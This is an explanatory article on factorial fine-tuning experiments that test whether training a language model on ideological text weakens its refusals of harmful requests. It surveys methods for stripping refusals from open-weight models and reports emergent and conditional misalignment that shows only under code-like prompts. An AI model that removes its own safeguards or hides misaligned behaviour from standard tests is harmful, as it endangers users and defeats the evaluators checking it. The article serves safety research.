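# Crossed fine-tuning experiments that vary ideological content and refusal data independently

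## Why ideology and refusal removal need to be varied separately

A crossed fine-tuning experiment trains several copies of one language model, each on a different combination of data, so that researchers can see which kind of data changes which behaviour. The two kinds here are text that leans consistently towards some political or moral position, and examples that teach a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Researchers want to learn whether changing the values a model expresses also changes its willingness to help with harm.

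People already change the ideology of language models and remove their refusals, sometimes in the same model. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns a question into an answer, and anyone who downloads the weights can alter them. One popular alteration removes refusals, the replies in which a model declines a request. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind that appeared on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports over 6,000 models made with one technique, compared with about 600 in 2024. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey from Drexel University, 20 modified models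 complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

Some of the people who remove refusals also have political aims. In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford argued that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve their own model, and he removed both refusals and "biased answers" from the training data. A later release of his, Lazarus AI's *ReAligned Qwen3.5 2B*, is an Alibaba model with modifications intended to remove both its refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government and the official framing of those subjects. According to its model card (the documentation published with it), its score on a benchmark for ideological bias fell from 84.2% to 4.1%. The training also rewarded the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests unrelated to politics, but the card has no measurement of whether it still does.

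If tests found such a model more willing than the original to help with fraud, the cause might be the political retraining, the training to answer requests the original refused, or further training of any kind. Comparing the release with the original cannot separate these causes, because the two models differ in all three ways.

Collecting more releases does not solve the problem. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, the maintainer of a Hugging Face leaderboard for uncensored models announced a plan to give models the Political Compass test and report the results beside the leaderboard's other scores. The test is a questionnaire that places respondents on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian axes. Such a table might well show that models with certain politics refuse less, but it could not show why, because the person who removes the refusals also chooses the original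 model, the data and the politics.

### The model and the behaviours at stake

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the starting model, on a comparatively small, chosen dataset. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), for example, used between 50 and 200 question-and-answer pairs per dataset. Before fine-tuning, the starting model's developer has already trained it to continue text from an enormous corpus, then trained it on instructions and answers until it behaved like an assistant. Along the way, the developer also taught it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

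A crossed experiment needs a starting model that follows instructions and reliably refuses harmful requests before it is fine-tuned. A model without instruction training has few refusals, so refusal-removing data would have almost nothing to remove, and the model may respond to a harmful request with useless, rambling text. Papers often call the starting model the "base model", but many researchers use that term only for a model with no instruction training. Graham and colleagues use "base" for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that has had extensive instruction training. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "vanilla" Llama-2 7B, but Meta released Llama-2 both with and without chat training.

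Researchers then track two outcomes, expressed values and hazard compliance. A model's expressed values are the political and moral positions its answers take on questions outside its fine-tuning data. The questions must be outside that data because a model that repeats the tax opinions in its training examples has only learnt those examples. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers about economics also moved it rightwards on criminal justice and the environment, and that left-leaning answers moved it leftwards. Hazard compliance is the share of harmful requests for which a model gives real assistance. An incoherent reply does not count, even if it contains no refusal.

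Refusal and ideology can be hard to measure separately. A model that declines a political question shows no position to score, so removing its refusals may seem to change its values when it only reveals them. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) compared two models with versions whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, without adding any political text. He scored their answers about Taiwan and the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown from −1 (the position of the People's Republic of China) to +1 (that of the Republic of China, Taiwan). In NVIDIA's Bolt, the edit changed the score by at most 0.06. In a Qwen model from Alibaba, it removed every refusal about 1989 and raised the score by 0.21 to 0.34, though the edited model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Some part of Qwen's stance did change, since the score is based on yes-or-no questions that all four models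 nearly always answered, and answers replacing refusals would therefore not easily explain the rise.

The last term is persona, the consistent character that a model's answers suggest. A model may come across as a cautious civil servant whether the subject is pensions, medicine or gardening. The term doesn't imply that the model has an inner life.

### Two explanations for a joint change

If political fine-tuning changes hazard compliance, one explanation is persona-level coupling, in which expressed values and hazard compliance change together because both depend on the model's persona. Similarly, a teenager who joins a group of rule-breakers may form new opinions about the police and become willing to cover for a friend who steals, without being taught either, because she has come to see herself as a different sort of person. In a language model, the political examples would shift the persona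 as a whole, including how it responds to harmful requests.

Graham and colleagues favour the explanation that a model trained on political opinions infers a "latent ideological identity" from its examples and applies it to new topics. Experiments on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow harmful dataset produces broad harmful behaviour, lend this some support. So does *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026), which reports suppressing refusals in two small chat models by pushing their internal activity towards a compliant persona, although many of the resulting answers were incoherent. It is therefore plausible that a model's persona affects whether it refuses. But a persona chosen for its compliance is very different from a conservative or socialist one, so the link from politics to refusal needs separate evidence.

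The rival explanation is that the joint change is a data artifact, caused by some incidental property of the training data, such as its tone, topic or volume. By analogy, a hospital cook might return from six months in a steakhouse using more salt and butter and out of the habit of checking allergy cards. He lost the habit because he stopped practising it, not because he came to think allergies were unimportant, and he would have lost it in a vegan café too.

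Language models show this kind of drift. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) found that even harmless instruction data can weaken a model's safeguards, which researchers mostly explain as forgetting of safety training. Expressed values drift too. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning for tasks such as classification and summarisation had a significant effect on models' scores in political questionnaires. This makes it hard to use "neutral" text as a fixed baseline.

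Removing refusals also has side effects. The experiments in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) used weight edits, like Ko's, and a decision task with nothing to refuse; the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions. Suppressing refusals shifted the optimism of the decisions in the same direction in two model families, but the models' expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. If the edit had simply produced a bolder character, confidence should have risen in both.

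Both explanations can fit a single result, as in the study by Choi and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2 towards 154 profiles of human values, such as a strong preference for power or for tradition, and prompted them with sentence openings likely to draw toxic continuations. The probability of toxicity averaged 30.93%, against 17.02% for the model before fine-tuning and between 4.89% and 17.61% for copies trained on four ordinary datasets. Choi and colleagues attribute the increase to the values themselves. They also checked whether toxic training text could explain it, and found that only 5 of more than 8,000 samples scored as even potentially toxic.

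That check is useful, but it doesn't rule out many other artifacts. The value dataset had about 8,000 items, while the comparison datasets had between 14,000 and 52,000. The value dataset consisted of arguments for and against positions on social issues, whereas the others contained general instructions, grammar corrections and chat summaries. A copy trained on arguments might write harsher continuations because of the genre, regardless of the values it had absorbed. On one of the bias measures, the share of negative statements about disfavoured groups, the copy trained to summarise chats did worse than the value-trained copies.

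### What crossing the ingredients adds

The smallest useful grid has four cells, one for each combination of settings. Researchers train copies of the starting model on either ideological text or matched neutral text, and in each case train some copies with refusal-removing data and some without. If there is persona-level coupling, hazard compliance should change in the cell with ideological text alone, even though no example there taught the model to answer a harmful request. The cell with neutral text alone is the control. If hazard compliance changes just as much there, the cause is further training rather than ideology. The cell with neutral text and refusal-removing data shows whether removing refusals also changes the values the model expresses. The cell with both ingredients reproduces the bundled release. Comparing all four cells shows what each ingredient does on average (the main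 effects) and whether its effect depends on the other (the interaction). The grid can attribute a change to the ideological text, but if that text is also angrier than the neutral text, only closer matching can separate the effect of the ideology from that of the anger.

Developers who want models with different values but the same safeguards against serious harm need to know whether the data or the persona weakens refusals. If the data is the cause, better-matched or better-mixed data should fix the problem. If the persona is the cause, cleaning the data will not be enough, and developers would have to test how each new set of values affects refusals. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thomson*, a report from a team at Thomson Reuters, that a wide range of institutions can align an open model with their own written constitution. They include results for Snowdon, a pair of Qwen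 models that a joint laboratory of Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London re-aligned in this way. The small model's political neutrality score rose from 78.5 to 91.5, while its adversarial safety score fell from 89.2 to 87.7. The large model's neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while its adversarial safety score fell from 95.9 to 78.8.

How much political re-alignment weakens a model's refusals of unsafe requests seems to depend heavily on the method. According to the model card for the small Snowdon, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, the model refused 98.5% of unsafe requests before re-alignment and 97.8% after it. With a simpler version of the same weight edit, adjusted to produce an equally large political change, it refused only 73.2%. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports a similar contrast. One technique cut a Qwen model's refusals of politically sensitive questions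 from 92% to 24% and kept its score on a test of harmful requests at 99%, while with other techniques that score fell to between 81% and 84%.

These figures count against any claim that giving a model new politics must remove its safeguards. They are poor evidence on persona, however, because the political fault the developers set out to correct was largely a habit of refusing. Changing the politics meant removing some refusals, so ideology and refusal again changed together.

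Searches of the arXiv preprint server up to October 2026 found no study that runs the full grid, though one could exist in a journal, blog post or model card. Published work covers parts of it. Graham and colleagues tested ideological text without refusal-removing data, as did *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), which fine-tuned identical models towards American conservative and liberal output. Choi and colleagues ran a similar test with personal values instead of political ones, using ordinary datasets for comparison. Ko's pairs come close to the cell with refusal removal and no ideology, but their refusals were removed by editing weights, which adds no training data. Releases such as the Lazarus AI model resemble the cell that combines both, but have no matching models for the other three cells. Comparing across the cells today therefore means comparing different starting models, trained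 on different data and given different tests.

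## The crossed design and how its results are read

Statisticians call the four-cell grid a two-by-two factorial design. Its factors are the text and the refusal-removing data, and copies that don't get refusal-removing data get the same amount of benign control data instead. The table gives each cell a label:

| | Neutral text | Ideological text |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals intact | N0 | I0 |
| Refusals removed | N1 | I1 |

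Each symbol stands for the average score of the copies in that cell on the outcome the researchers are analysing. "Refusals intact" means that no training example in that row targets refusals, though the model may still lose some.

Every trained copy is used in more than one comparison. With five copies per cell, for instance, researchers estimate the effect of ideology by comparing ten copies with the other ten, then regroup the same twenty to estimate the effect of refusal removal. The textbook chapter *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* gives this reuse as one reason factorial experiments are efficient.

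Filling the bottom row with an uncensored model that someone else has published, and fine-tuning it only on the text, would take less work. Comparisons within that row would still be sound, but a difference between the rows might come from the published model's size or original training rather than its missing refusals. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes the same problem in medicine. A drug might work better in people with a certain hair colour because that colour is associated with some gene, in which case dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect.

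### Left, right and balanced text

A grid with one kind of ideological text cannot separate the effect of a political position from the effect of political subject matter. A fuller version uses four kinds of text: neutral text on non-political subjects, balanced text that answers political questions without taking a side, and left-leaning and right-leaning texts that answer the same questions. Crossing these with two refusal settings gives eight cells.

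B, L and R stand for balanced, left and right. When refusals are intact, B0 − N0 is the effect of political subject matter, (L0 + R0)/2 − B0 is the effect of taking a side, and R0 − L0 is the effect of taking the right side rather than the left. Researchers can calculate the same differences in the bottom row.

Left-leaning and right-leaning text need separate cells because opposite effects would cancel if the two were combined. If left-leaning text raised hazard compliance by 4 points and right-leaning text lowered it by 4, a single "ideological" cell averaging the two would show no change. Some cancelling is almost certain for expressed values, since the two kinds of text shift the answers in opposite directions.

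### The starting model as an outside reference

Researchers should also test the starting model, but keep its results separate from the grid. It has had no further training, so it differs from every cell in more than the two factors. Suppose it complies with 2% of harmful requests, the neutral cell with 4% and the ideological cell with 8%. The ideological cell is 6 percentage points above the starting model, but 2 of those points also appear after training on neutral text, so only the other 4 could be due to ideology.

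Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, ran a two-by-two experiment that measured safety, though neither factor was ideological. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code, German summaries and science questions in sequence, and crossed two ways of protecting refusals. One was to train on 500 extra examples whose answers refused harmful requests and helped with harmless ones. The other was to use the same 500 examples to keep the model's output scores close to those of the starting model.

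Copies with neither protection complied with harmful requests more than the starting models did. With the extra answers alone, Mistral's hazard compliance averaged 51.1 points below its starting level. The right comparison is with copies that had the same fine-tuning but neither protection, so the effect of the extra answers was larger than 51.1 points.

### Row effects, main effects and interaction

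The next table gives the formulas and an invented example in which the ideological text leans right. When refusals are intact, hazard compliance is 4% with neutral text and 8% with ideological text. After refusal removal, it is 60% and 75%. Expressed values run from −100 (consistently left-wing) to +100 (consistently right-wing), and the scores are −10 and +30 in the top row and −6 and +38 in the bottom row.

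| Quantity | Formula | Hazard compliance (percentage points) | Expressed values (score points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ideology, refusals intact | I0 − N0 | 4 | 40 |
| Effect of ideology, refusals removed | I1 − N1 | 15 | 44 |
| Main effect of ideology | [(I0 − N0) + (I1 − N1)] / 2 | 9.5 | 42 |
| Main effect of refusal removal | [(N1 − N0) + (I1 − I0)] / 2 | 61.5 | 6 |
| Interaction | (I1 − N1) − (I0 − N0) | 11 | 4 |

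Two of the main effects only confirm that the training worked. Ideological text should move expressed values (42 points here), and refusal-removing data should raise hazard compliance (61.5 points). If either number were close to zero, the rest of the table would mean little. The experiment is meant to measure the other two main effects, which are the effect of ideological text on hazard compliance and the effect of refusal removal on expressed values.

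The interaction is 11 points whichever factor one starts from. Ideological text raises hazard compliance by 11 more points when refusals are removed than when they are intact. Removing refusals raises compliance by 67 points with ideological text and by 56 with neutral text, which is also a difference of 11.

Authors use these terms differently, so a paper needs to print its formulas. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012), a standard source on factorial experiments, defines each factorial effect as the average of one half of the cells minus the average of the other half. This definition agrees with the table for main effects, but for the interaction it compares the average of N0 and I1 with the average of I0 and N1, which gives 5.5 points instead of 11. Regression output can also mislead. When each factor is coded 0 or 1, as is usual, the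 coefficient that many people call the "main effect" of ideology is its effect when refusals are intact. VanderWeele and Knol show that this coefficient compares only two cells and leaves out the bottom row.

The main effect of 9.5 points also matches neither row of the example, because it averages the 4 points that ideology adds in one row and the 15 it adds in the other.

The first test of persona-level coupling is I0 − N0, the effect of ideology on hazard compliance with refusals intact. Suppose the bottom row had been 60% and 64%. The interaction would be zero, but ideological text would have raised hazard compliance by 4 points in the top row, as coupling predicts. A researcher who tested only the interaction would report that ideology and refusal were unrelated.

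The opposite mistake is possible too. With 4% in both top cells, and 60% and 75% below, the interaction would be a striking 15 points, but there would be no sign that ideological text alone weakens refusals. (A later section covers what each pattern implies about personas.)

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied the same interaction formula separately to hazard compliance and to over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model declines. Measuring over-refusal was essential because, on Mistral, training on the extra answers alone raised over-refusal by 53.4 points on one test of harmless requests, about as much as the training lowered hazard compliance. Keeping the outputs close to those of the starting model had much smaller effects, lowering hazard compliance by 5.4 points and raising over-refusal by 5.1.

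On Mistral, copies with both protections were more willing to help with harm than copies trained on the extra answers alone, so the other protection must have worked against the extra answers. Two protections that each lower a percentage will often overlap because the percentage can't fall below zero, but that limit would only keep the second protection from helping and wouldn't explain an increase.

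### Percentage points or log-odds

The 11-point interaction in the invented example depends on measuring compliance in percentage points, and it nearly disappears when compliance is measured in odds. The odds of compliance are the share of requests a model helps with divided by the share it doesn't, so 75% compliance means odds of 3 to 1. Ideological text raises the odds from 4/96 to 8/92 with refusals intact, a ratio of about 2.1, and from 60/40 to 75/25 with refusals removed, a ratio of 2.0.

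Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns ratios into differences:

log-odds(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

On this scale, the effect of ideology is 0.74 in the top row and 0.69 in the bottom row, so the interaction is close to zero (−0.04). If we compare ratios of percentages instead, ideology doubles compliance in the top row but multiplies it by only 1.25 in the bottom row, so the interaction is clearly negative. The same results can therefore give a positive, negative or near-zero interaction, depending on the scale.

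All of these calculations are correct. In a simplified picture, each harmful request needs a certain push before the model will answer it, and ideological text gives every request the same small push. This changes few answers when the model refuses nearly everything, because few requests are close to the point where the model would answer. It changes many more when the model complies with about 60% of requests, because many more are close to that point. The difference in percentage points measures how many answers changed, while the difference in log-odds comes closer to measuring the size of the push.

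VanderWeele and Knol describe a real case in which lung cancer affected 0.11% of non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% of non-smokers with it, 0.95% of smokers without it and 4.50% of smokers with it. Asbestos raised the risk by 3.55 percentage points among smokers and 0.56 among non-smokers, but it multiplied the risk by 4.7 among smokers and 6.1 among non-smokers. They point out that whenever both factors have some effect, there must be an interaction on at least one scale. Researchers who try several scales should therefore expect to find an interaction on one of them.

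Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team could report 11 percentage points if it hoped for a dramatic finding, or −0.04 in log-odds if it hoped for reassurance, for the same models. The choice should depend on the question. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs percentage points, because they want to know how many more harmful requests it will answer. Someone asking whether ideology acts more strongly once refusals are gone has better reason to use log-odds. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both, and preferably the raw figure for every cell, so that readers can do the arithmetic themselves.

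Two kinds of result don't depend on the choice of scale. One is the direction of the effect within a row, because 8% is more than 4% on any scale. The other is a crossover. If ideological text lowered hazard compliance with refusals intact and raised it with refusals removed, the reversal would appear on every scale.

Some evidence suggests that a transformed scale suits this sort of data. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. They used the probit scale, which, like log-odds, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the rates inside and outside the training field lay close to a straight line, which accounted for at least about 90% of the variation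 in all 14 pairings of fields in their main analysis. Predictions for a model left out of the fitting were less accurate for unsafe answers, where the median was 67%. The study did not cross two factors, so it doesn't show that the effects of ideology and refusal removal would add up on either scale.

### Floors and ceilings

Changing the strength of the refusal-removing data can reverse the sign of the interaction. The table below adds an invented third case, in which that data is so effective that the model complies with nearly everything.

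| Hazard compliance, neutral text | Hazard compliance, ideological text | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8% | 4 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 75% | 15 | 2.0 |
| 97% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Ideology roughly doubles the odds every time. But if the bottom row of the grid were 97% and 98.5%, the interaction in percentage points would be 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. Ideology would seem to matter less once refusals were gone, but only because compliance was already too close to 100% to rise much. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking in a pilot run that the refusal-removing data leaves hazard compliance well short of 100%.

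The floor is a bigger problem because it affects the row that matters most for coupling. A well-protected starting model may comply with none of 200 harmful requests either before or after ideological training. The text may still have had an effect, by bringing the model closer to complying with many of them but not close enough to comply with any.

Log-odds don't solve this, because the log-odds of 0% are not finite. Mukherjee and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty on the probit scale by adding a half to the number of positive answers and one to the total, so that 0 out of 200 becomes 0.5 out of 201. This correction keeps every cell in the analysis, but it makes tiny differences look large. Going from 0 to 1 harmful answer in 200 triples the corrected odds of compliance. A test that includes some borderline requests, which the starting model sometimes answers, would leave room for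 the compliance rate to rise or fall.

### Mixed or sequential training

For the cell that combines the ideological text with the refusal-removing data, researchers can shuffle the two datasets together and train once, or train on one and then the other. If they train in sequence, the second round can overwrite what the model learnt in the first, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, compared training on maths, programming and general chat data in sequence with training on all three mixed together. The smallest model they tested, LLaMA-7B, scored 49.1 on a maths test after training on maths alone, 47.5 after training on the mixture, and 31.4 after training on programming, then maths, then chat. Larger models lost less, but the 33-billion-parameter version still lost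 over 10 points when trained in sequence, compared with about 1 when trained on the mixture.

When a model is fine-tuned on several tasks in turn, reversing the order can change which task it gets worse at. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) trained a Qwen model on four customer-support tasks in turn, and the model's score on the first, recognising what a customer wants, fell from 99.5 to 25.9. When that task came last, its score was 98.9, and the score fell instead on the task that now came first. The loss was much smaller with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With LoRA, the first task kept a score of 78.6.

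In a crossed experiment, this kind of forgetting can look like an interaction. Suppose that in the invented example the researchers train on ideological text first, and the refusal-removing data then erases about half of that text's effect. Hazard compliance in the cell with both treatments would be perhaps 67% instead of 75%, and the interaction would shrink from 11 points to 3. On the log-odds scale, it would go from almost nothing to clearly negative. These shifts would occur because the model had lost some of the effect of its ideological training, not because the relation between ideology and refusal had changed.

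If the cell with both ingredients scores much closer to neutral on expressed values than the cell with ideological text alone, the second stage has probably overwritten the first. It also helps to give every cell two stages, with benign control data in place of any missing ingredient, so that all the ideological copies go through some later training. The cells still aren't fully equal, because refusal-removing data may overwrite more, or less, than benign data does.

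Later training doesn't always make a model forget earlier training. In *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025), the order of the stages changed scores by no more than 0.2 points, because each stage trained its own set of added weights. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that learnt one rule and then a revised version of it usually ended up more accurate than models trained directly on the final rule, at least when all their weights could change. But the second stage in that experiment built on the first, whereas refusal-removing data doesn't build on political opinions in any obvious way.

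The starting model learned to refuse in an earlier training stage, so fine-tuning in any cell of the grid, including the neutral one, can make it forget some of its safety training. How much it forgets seems to depend partly on the content of the later training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained on their three tasks in all six orders, and much of the variation in final hazard compliance depended on which task came last.

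Mixing is the better default for the main grid because neither dataset comes last in training. However, it can leave misalignment that standard test questions miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary helpful chat with programming answers containing hidden security flaws, a dataset known to cause emergent misalignment. They tried both mixing the two and training on them in sequence. When they mixed them, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even with 90% flawed code. But when they asked for the same answers in a format resembling code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% flawed code and 25.0% with 90%. When they trained on the flawed code first and then on 10,000 chat examples, the rate under the code-like format was only 0.41%. The gap is very large, although the comparison isn't exact because the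 amounts of data differed between the two set-ups.

A model trained on a mixture of datasets can apparently learn to behave one way in contexts that resemble one dataset and another way elsewhere. In the cell with both ingredients, a model might express its new politics only when a question looks political, and help with harmful requests only when they resemble its refusal-removing examples. Standard tests could then miss a real change. Researchers who mix the data therefore need to repeat both sets of tests in all four cells with prompts styled after each training dataset. The neutral copies need these tests too because a new prompt style may also change their answers. If more training runs are possible, researchers could train two extra versions of the combined cell on one dataset after the other, one version for each order, to show how far the result depends on mixing.

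## Ideological text: how it is built and what it changes

To fill the ideological cells, researchers need text that consistently takes one political side and otherwise resembles the text in the neutral cells. The first requirement is easy to meet. Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) and *PoliTune* (2024) moved chat models left or right by fine-tuning them on partisan material, some of it from political magazines and social media. The second is harder because left-wing and right-wing magazines also differ in subject matter, vocabulary, anger and accuracy, and any of these differences might affect how a model responds to a harmful request.

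### Two hundred economics questions

Graham and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the same questions for both sides. They took 200 questions about economics and had a language model write three answers to each: right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced. One question is about the best tax base. In the right-leaning answer, taxes on capital and profits discourage investment, and taxing consumption is better. In the left-leaning answer, governments should tax capital gains and wealth because the richest people hold so much of both. The balanced answer covers the trade-offs between efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. All three are in dry academic prose, with no slurs or conspiracy theories.

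Each dataset also had to stay within economics, a requirement Graham and colleagues call topic containment. They filtered the answers by keyword and then reviewed them by hand, so that if the model's answers on criminal justice later shifted, it could not just be repeating its training data.

They also made two variants to see whether the style of the data matters. They rephrased the same answers in ChatGPT's conversational tone for the first, keeping the questions, structure and content. They wrote left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced answers to 62 practical business and finance questions for the second, the sort of material a company might use for fine-tuning.

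### How far the answers moved

To measure the change, Graham and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For a prompt p on topic k, the shift is

Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, starting model)

where s̄ is the average score over several answers to the same prompt. If the starting model averaged 0.55 on a question about sentencing and the fine-tuned copy averaged 0.25, the shift would be −0.30, a move to the right. They averaged these shifts over the prompts in each topic and then over ten topics outside economics, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste.

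The right-leaning copy of GPT-4.1 moved by −0.19 on average and the left-leaning copy by +0.17. The paper gives the left-leaning figure as +0.20 elsewhere, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. The right-leaning copy moved furthest on criminal justice, by −0.32, and least on cultural taste, by −0.13. Answers to 46 control questions on topics such as jigsaw puzzles barely moved.

GPT-4.1 was both the starting model and the judge here, so a check without a judge is useful. Graham and colleagues provided one by rewriting 159 questions as choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option. The right-leaning copy chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-leaning copy 84%.

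The next table compares the three kinds of text across two tones and two starting models. The GPT-4.1 figures are averages of the results for the ten topics, so they differ slightly from the paper's headline figures.

| Economics answers | GPT-4.1, academic tone | GPT-4.1, assistant's tone | Gemma-3 12B, academic tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Balanced | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
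| Left-leaning | +0.19 | +0.16 | +0.09 |

The balanced copy of GPT-4.1 also moved right, and in the academic tone it did so on all ten topics. Graham and colleagues conclude that "balanced" economics still has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The shift also looks like a return to the midpoint, since GPT-4.1 scored 0.54 on held-out economics questions before fine-tuning, slightly left of the midpoint, and the balanced copy scored 0.50.

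The drift, whatever its cause, affects how the other two results compare. Measured against the starting model, the left-leaning and right-leaning texts seem to have effects of about the same size. Measuring against the balanced copy instead isolates the effect of taking a side. On that measure, the right-leaning text moved GPT-4.1 by −0.15 and the left-leaning text moved it by +0.24.

The results were weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google. On the judged scores of open-ended answers, the left-leaning copy moved by +0.09 and the right-leaning copy by only −0.04, less than the balanced copy did. A Gemma copy trained on accurate, dry answers about food safety, with no political content, moved by −0.03, so the right-leaning position may have contributed nothing to these scores. The position did have some effect on the forced-choice questions, where the right-leaning copy chose the left-leaning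 option 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the balanced copy and 39% for the unmodified model.

The food-safety result is a good reason to include neutral non-political text in the crossed experiment, as well as balanced political text. Without the non-political text, a researcher could easily mistake the effect of dry prose for a rightward shift in the model's politics.

### Prompting with the same examples

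Graham and colleagues also asked whether fine-tuning achieves anything that a prompt couldn't. They gave the unmodified GPT-4.1 a few-shot prompt with five random question-and-answer pairs from a training set, followed by a new question, and told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different draws of examples.

On new economics questions, few-shot prompting had an effect close to that of fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples moved the answers by −0.21 and left-leaning ones by +0.17, compared with −0.26 and +0.24 after fine-tuning. On the ten other topics, left-leaning examples still moved the answers by about +0.15, roughly three-quarters of fine-tuning's effect. But right-leaning examples moved them by only about −0.01, compared with about −0.20 after fine-tuning, and on criminal justice the right-leaning examples moved the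 answers to the left.

Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a low-compute way to preview the direction in which fine-tuning will move a model. This seems to work for left-leaning text, but for right-leaning text the preview showed almost no change outside economics, while fine-tuning caused large changes in other areas. A crossed experiment therefore needs pilot training runs with both kinds of text.

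### Dilution by other data

In a further test, Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 generic answers about programming, productivity and other practical matters. The left-leaning copy's average shift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10 but remained statistically significant on all ten topics. The right-leaning copy's shift shrank to −0.02 and was significant only on the environment and science. Both copies were trained on as many economics examples as before, so the generic answers must have diluted the examples' effect. Graham and colleagues suggest that the right-leaning text lost more of its effect because it ran against GPT-4.1's existing lean to the left.

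Every cell of a crossed experiment includes a second dataset, which could dilute the ideological text enough to ruin the experiment. If right-leaning text barely changes expressed values once the control data is mixed in, unchanged hazard compliance is no evidence about whether values and compliance are linked. Researchers should therefore use a pilot run to check that the copies still express the intended politics after mixing, and increase the share of ideological text if they don't. They should check the cells with refusal-removing data separately, because that data may dilute the ideology by a different amount.

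### The nearest tests to hazard compliance

Graham and colleagues did not measure hazard compliance in the main experiments or the appendices. Their closest test used 40 prompts in which users describe a dangerous delusion or plan, such as giving up chemotherapy. The judge scored each answer from 0 (full agreement with the user) to 1 (full pushback). Unmodified GPT-4.1 scored 0.74.

| Pushback after fine-tuning | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
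|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Assistant's tone | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Business and finance | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

In the first two rows, the partisan copies pushed back slightly more than the balanced copy, whichever side they took. This is weak evidence against the idea that a political persona makes a model less careful. The right-leaning business copy is an exception, and its score of 0.51 would be worrying if it recurred across training runs. The test had only 40 prompts, though, and it measured how well the copies correct mistaken users, which is a different skill from refusing malicious ones.

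The other relevant test measured how extreme the models' opinions became. It used 85 prompts on right-wing themes such as race science, many of which pushed the model towards an extreme answer, and scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The unmodified model scored 0.09, and the right-leaning and balanced copies both scored 0.28. When Graham and colleagues repeated the test with five answers per prompt, the scores were equivalent to 0.14 for the unmodified model, 0.40 for the right-leaning copy and 0.29 for the balanced copy. The balanced copy had learned no right-leaning position, yet its increase in the repeat was more than half as large as the right-leaning copy's.

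Training on one-sided text mattered much more when the prompt didn't push the model toward an extreme answer. On eight open questions that only asked the model's view of a group or topic, the right-leaning copy gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 1% for the left-leaning copy and zero for the balanced copy and the unmodified model. Graham and colleagues' results cannot show whether a copy that volunteers such opinions also helps with fraud or weapons, which a crossed experiment would have shown.

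### Value training and harmful requests

Two other studies did test harmful requests, though they trained models on personal or conversational values instead of political positions. Choi and colleagues used a psychological theory that describes people by how much they value ten things, including power, tradition, security and hedonism. Of their 154 profiles, 140 came from respondents to the European Social Survey and 14 were artificial extremes, such as a person who cares only about power. They trained each copy of Llama-2 first to write arguments that suited its profile, then to predict how much a person with that profile would agree with various statements.

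Choi and colleagues describe these copies as only slightly riskier than other fine-tuned models in tests of toxicity and bias, although the gap in toxicity was considerable. They also gave the copies 1,030 harmful instructions from two collections, which together cover 25 categories of harm, and estimated how the share of harmful responses varied with the strength of each value.

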